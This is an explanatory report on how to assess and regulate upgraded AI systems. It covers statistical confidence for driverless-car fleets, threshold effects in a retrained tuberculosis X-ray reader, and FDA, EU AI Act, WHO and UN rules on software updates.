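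Without an argument of this kind, an assessor will find it hard to defend a precise level of confidence in a retrained network, such as 95%. Calculating the safety claim for several values is more informative. If the claim holds at 70% as well as at 95%, the uncertainty matters little, but if it holds only at 95%, it depends mainly on the assessor's opinion of the upgrade.

### Scaling up as evidence grows

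An operator that cannot show in advance that a system is safe enough for a large fleet can start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast the fleet can grow. They ask how much further it can travel before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, instead of estimating a lifetime failure rate. They call this distance the confidence horizon.

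In the simplest version, the operator begins with some confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults. If that initial confidence is 90%, then after any distance without a mishap, the operator can be at least 95% confident that the system will cover a further three times that distance without one. If it is 92%, the same confidence extends to a further five times the distance. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably last a while longer. The worst case is a failure rate in between, low enough to have caused no mishap so far but high enough to cause one soon.

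A growing fleet uses up this distance faster. If the operator adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time. A horizon of *k* times the past distance then lasts √(*k* + 1) − 1 times as long as the fleet has been operating. With *k* = 3, a year without mishaps supports one more year for this fleet, compared with three for a fleet of constant size.

In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles for restricted sites such as mines operate for 24 months without a mishap, and the operator has 92% initial confidence. This record of 120 vehicle-months supports another 600, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. But if the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the period the record supports drops to about 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

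For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting with confidence in a very low accident rate, because nobody could credibly claim that the system has no faults. In their example, the operator is 80% confident that the rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence that no accident will happen during the trial. The operator could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months would support 39 more, or about four months with nine cars. Treating the accident rate as zero works as an approximation for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, because over that period the rate adds only about 1% to the risk.

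The calculation assumes that the chance of a mishap per kilometre stays the same. It is therefore valid only between upgrades, unless the operator can show that each change does not reduce safety. Otherwise, the operator can repeat the process for every release, installing the new version in a few cars first and leaving the rest on the old one. This limits the damage from a bad release, even if nobody can say precisely how likely one is.

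A single accident also destroys the confidence built up using the simplest version of the method, because it disproves the assumption that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in a trial, when a safe system should have no accidents. But it makes that version unsuitable for a large fleet, where even an acceptably safe system will eventually have some.

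### Do all kilometres count equally?

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises models that use a single failure rate for all driving, including those based on conservative Bayesian inference. A mile on a quiet motorway is not as dangerous as a mile in a busy city. If the share of driving in condition *i* is *ψ*ᵢ and the failure rate in that condition is *θ*ᵢ, the overall rate is

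*θ* = Σ *ψ*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ.

Suppose a car fails 0.2 times per million kilometres on motorways and twice per million in cities. If 90% of its driving is on motorways, its overall rate is 0.38 per million. If an upgrade allows it to do half its driving in cities, the overall rate rises to 1.1 per million, even though the car is no worse on either kind of road. The mix of driving also matters when a car has had no failures. If it has driven 3 million kilometres without a failure, but only 100,000 of them at night, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 failures per million kilometres for night driving, the same as if the developer had discarded the other 2.9 million.

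Popov finds, in what he calls contrived examples, that a model with separate conditions can give a more pessimistic assessment than its prior even after accident-free driving. This could happen, for instance, if the test drives show that dangerous conditions are more common than the assessor had assumed.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that conservative inference would have remained conservative in Popov's comparison if it had included the operating conditions. The method gives a worst-case result only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor supplies. This answers the mathematical criticism but not the practical one, since an assessor who omits the conditions can still get an optimistic result.

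Missing details about failures can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily, but a log may record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference to their results if there have been no failures, but it can change them enormously after just one.

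In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the assessor ignores the type of error, the monitor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the earlier bound. If the assessor considers the type and assumes that each type has at least a tiny minimum probability, the monitor needs about 10 trillion. Without that minimum, no number of correct decisions is enough. In the worst case, the assessor had believed that a sufficiently reliable monitor would never make that type of error, so after one such error the assessor must conclude that this monitor is not sufficiently reliable.

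These results show that a calculation can be far too optimistic when the log leaves out the type of failure. They are not practical targets for testing, because they depend on extreme assumptions and no fleet could collect trillions of decisions for every upgrade. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence. A log with two failures of unknown type has three combinations to check.

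The results apply only to periods between significant updates, such as further training or a change of decision threshold. A new threshold can interrupt the record even if the network stays the same, because it reduces one type of failure and increases the other. A useful log therefore includes the software version, configuration and driving conditions for each decision.

The assumption of independence is another weak point. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites evidence that small departures from independence can significantly change the results. A system can build up a long clean record in a month of dry weather, but that record is little evidence of how it will perform in the first week of snow.

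### Crash records that span several versions

If a driverless-car operator publishes one crash rate for its whole history, that rate is an average of all the versions it has used, weighted by how far each has driven. It can look reassuring even when the latest version's own record does not. Here is a hypothetical record for three generations of sensors and software:

| Generation | Distance (million km) | Crashes | Crashes per million km |
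|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Second | 28 | 15 | 0.54 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| All | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |

The operator could correctly report fewer than one crash per million kilometres. But the third generation, which passengers now use, has crashed almost three times as often as the second. This might be chance. If both generations had the same true crash rate, the third would still have about a 9% chance of crashing three or more times in 2 million kilometres. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per million, so its true rate could be lower than the second generation's or eight times as high.

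A pooled record like this supports a claim about the operator's average past safety. Applying it to the current generation, as with any old record, requires confidence that the newer system is an improvement. Outsiders could check this only if the operator published distances driven and crashes separately for each sensor and software generation, and for the main driving conditions. Otherwise, a drop in the crash rate caused by a move to easier roads could be mistaken for the benefit of a better camera.

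Minor crashes and near misses are more frequent than deaths, so they can reveal a difference between versions much sooner. Bishop and colleagues describe near misses as one of several possible early indicators of safety, but say that the main difficulty is knowing how these relate to accidents. An upgrade can change that relationship. A sharper camera might prevent most scrapes in car parks without helping the car to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road. The number of minor crashes would then fall much faster than the risk of a fatal one.

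## When does an upgraded system need fresh approval?

Regulators generally require a fresh review when an upgrade could affect safety or performance, unless they agreed to it in advance. Upgrades that change a product's errors but not its purpose are the difficult cases. Whether anyone outside the company examines them often depends on what the manufacturer planned and measured.

Take a chest X-ray reader for tuberculosis that its manufacturer retrains on twice as much data, leaving the recommended threshold at 50. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease:

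| | Old version, threshold 50 | New version, threshold 50 | New version, threshold 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 100 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 | 2,970 | 990 | 1,980 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% | 80% |

With a threshold of 35, the new version would find as many cases as the old one and raise a third fewer false alarms. At the unchanged threshold of 50, it misses twice as many cases as the old one.

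### Changes agreed in advance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 through the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. To use this route, a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. After clearance, the manufacturer must submit the device again for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use.

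A law of December 2022 created an exception. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The latest guidance on these plans, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts. The FDA's December 2024 edition, which has the same title, explains them in detail:

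- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific, testable changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass criteria, which the manufacturer must fix beforehand.
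- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers how the changes affect one another.

The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed.

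If a new version fails its pass criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, say, a file was corrupted, but it gives extra chances to pass by luck, as in the Moscow programme.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it.

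### Which data and devices can a plan cover?

A plan can cover retraining on new data from the intended patients, as long as the type and range of the input signal stay the same. It can also cover new makes, models or versions of an imaging device, and better performance in a subgroup of the original patients. The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical products:

| Product | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new submission |
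|---|---|---|
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to raise sensitivity, or adding X-ray machines on which it performs equally well | Also detecting a collapsed lung |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a thermal camera, or selling a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

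The ventilator example shows that a manufacturer must both name a change in the plan and carry it out in the agreed way. The list of permitted changes suggests that a plan could also cover a sharper X-ray detector if it specified the detector and the tests. A promise to support "future high-resolution machines" would probably be too vague, because changes must be specific and testable. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

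If the manufacturer of the retrained tuberculosis reader has no plan, it first has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Doubling the number of missed cases clearly could, but the manufacturer will discover the increase only if it tests the new version at a threshold of 50.

If the plan covers retraining, the outcome depends on its pass criteria. If the plan required only that the AUC not fall, the new version could pass and reach clinics without further review. If it required sensitivity at the recommended threshold to stay within 2 percentage points of the original, the new version would fail. The manufacturer could then lower the threshold to 35 only if the plan allowed it. The FDA's examples use sensitivity, specificity and false alarm rates, so its reviewers might well reject a plan based on AUC alone.

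Even a good plan may not protect a clinic that sets its own threshold, because the manufacturer cannot test every threshold clinics use. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and, where appropriate, summarise the changes made, the data behind them and the device's current performance. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. A summary that reported better accuracy but not the shift in scores would give the clinic no reason to reconsider its threshold.

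The FDA also limits how unreviewed changes can carry over to new products. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a new product by comparing it with an existing one must use the version the FDA authorised, without changes made later under a plan. Those changes can be included in the comparison once the FDA has cleared the updated device in a later submission. However, the FDA does not intend to reassess at that point whether the earlier changes were adequate, which makes its first review of the plan especially important.

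### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar exception for changes planned in advance. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, after a "substantial modification". This applies even if only existing customers will use the modified system. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

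Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A manufacturer that retrains its model in-house and then releases a new version would have to rely mainly on the definition in Article 3, which also exempts planned changes.

As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems. The Act will apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. An upgrade could therefore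 bring an old X-ray reader under the Act for the first time, which gives its manufacturer a reason to describe the upgrade as minor.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to X-ray readers. Manufacturers must tell their notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, about planned substantial changes to their quality management system or to the range of devices it covers. The software also needs a new device identifier if a modified algorithm changes its original performance. A hospital can see from the identifier that the retrained tuberculosis reader is a different version, but not that it needs a different threshold.

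Once the AI Act's duties apply, the retrained reader will need no new assessment if the manufacturer planned the retraining and the results stay within the planned limits. If the manufacturer did not plan the retraining, the reader will need a new assessment if the change affects its compliance with the Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. If the instructions state 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50, a fall to 80% would probably affect compliance. If they give only an AUC, the manufacturer could argue that the system has improved.

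Under the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if the hospital retrained the reader on its own patients' data and the manufacturer had not planned for that. Adjusting a threshold that the manufacturer designed for users to adjust is much less likely to count, because the manufacturer foresaw the change.

To help harmonise regulation, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on predetermined change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

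### New versions in tuberculosis screening

The World Health Organization (WHO) does not license software, but its recommendations influence which products tuberculosis programmes use. In March 2021, after reviewing evaluations of three products, it recommended computer-aided reading of chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. Programmes could also use other products that performed as well as those three, according to Qin and colleagues. By the time of their 2022 study, two of the three already had newer versions. In 2023, Fehr and colleagues wrote that there were no recommendations on adopting software updates. WHO may have changed its approach since then, so a programme should check whether the current guidance names a particular version or only a product.

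WHO's target for a test that decides who needs a laboratory test is at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In Dhaka, CAD4TB version 6 and qXR version 2, which WHO had reviewed, missed this target, while their successors met it. Limiting the recommendation to the reviewed versions would therefore have excluded these successors. But extending it to every new version would have been unsafe, because no version of CAD4TB that Fehr and colleagues tested in rural South Africa met the target at any threshold.

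If WHO's 2021 condition for other products also applied to new versions, the retrained reader could qualify, since it reaches 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity at a threshold of 35. A health ministry that checked only whether the software could reach the target would accept the upgrade, but its clinics would miss twice as many cases if nobody told them to lower the threshold from 50.

### Software updates and new sensors in cars

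In the EU, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates to approved vehicles. The manufacturer needs a certified software update management system, a set of procedures for assessing, recording and installing updates, and must determine whether each update affects a system covered by an approval. If the approval no longer covers the updated system, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval before releasing the update.

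Manufacturers can identify the software relevant to an approval by a number called the RXSWIN. The number must change when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the manufacturer concludes that a retrained pedestrian detector needs neither, the number can stay the same, so an unchanged RXSWIN does not prove that a car still has the same detector.

The regulation also requires that, if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle can return to its previous software or enter a safe state. This protects against a faulty installation, but not against an update that installs correctly and whose new detector misses more pedestrians than the old one.

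Standards for perception come from rules for particular functions, not from Regulation 156. One example is UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which controls a car's steering and speed on certain roads. For a system that operates at up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection distance of at least 46 metres, which testers verify. If the manufacturer changes a sensor on an approved vehicle type, it must notify the approval authority, which decides whether to require further tests. A change to the perception software goes through the assessment under Regulation 156.

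These checks can miss a change in the kinds of errors a system makes. Suppose a retrained detector recognises other cars from further away but misses pedestrians in dark clothing more often. It could still pass the distance test, and the authority would find the problem only if its other tests or the manufacturer's safety evidence covered such pedestrians.

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal agency has to approve a new perception system before it reaches the road, although the national regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

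### Faster updates or more independent testing?

Developers argue that slow reviews keep better software from patients. The Australian company Harrison.ai called US approval routes "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. It asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from premarket review. According to the American College of Radiology, the exemption would have let a company with one cleared product for detection, diagnosis or triage launch a similar one without a 510(k) submission, within certain limits and in exchange for monitoring after release.

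The petition concerned new products, but its main argument, that a manufacturer's past clearance is a reason to trust its next release, would also apply to updates. The FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release. The FDA also argued that a device's clearance may not show that its manufacturer is proficient in the processes used to develop it, let alone those needed for future devices.

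The tuberculosis reader shows both the strength and the main weakness of the developers' case. If the programme screens 10,000 people a month, delaying the new version, with its threshold set at 35, by six months causes 5,940 unnecessary laboratory tests. Releasing it immediately with the old threshold causes 60 additional missed cases over the same period. Testing the new version at the old threshold could reveal the problem before release, and would probably take much less than six months if the programme had enough stored X-rays with known results. A change control plan can include this test without requiring a separate FDA review for every update.

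The American College of Radiology, which says it represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists (ACR, 2026), responded to the petition with a list of conditions. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, these included greater transparency before and after release, and compulsory participation in independent registries that monitor how AI performs. A registry can reveal problems that a manufacturer's own tests miss, but only after the software is in use.

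Fehr and colleagues want regulators to require tuberculosis software companies to disclose what changed between versions and explain how users should adopt new ones. They also want WHO and regulators to make authorisation conditional on performance audits of successive versions. Developers have treated details of their updates as trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing a model's weights or code, but a much weaker one to publishing the old and new scores for the same set of X-rays. Those scores would reveal little about how the software works, and clinics could see from them that their thresholds might need to change.

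Qin and colleagues propose an independent centre that would quickly test each new version on X-rays from different parts of the world. Their own study shows how this could work. They ran the software on a server they controlled, and the developers had no access to the images before or after the test, so the developers could not use them to train the next version.

A central test could spare each country from repeating the basic comparison, but clinics would still need to set their own thresholds. Fehr and colleagues say it is unclear whether clinics need a new pilot study for each update or could rerun the software on stored X-rays from their own population. Stored X-rays should usually be enough to choose a provisional threshold, unless the clinic's patients or equipment have changed too.
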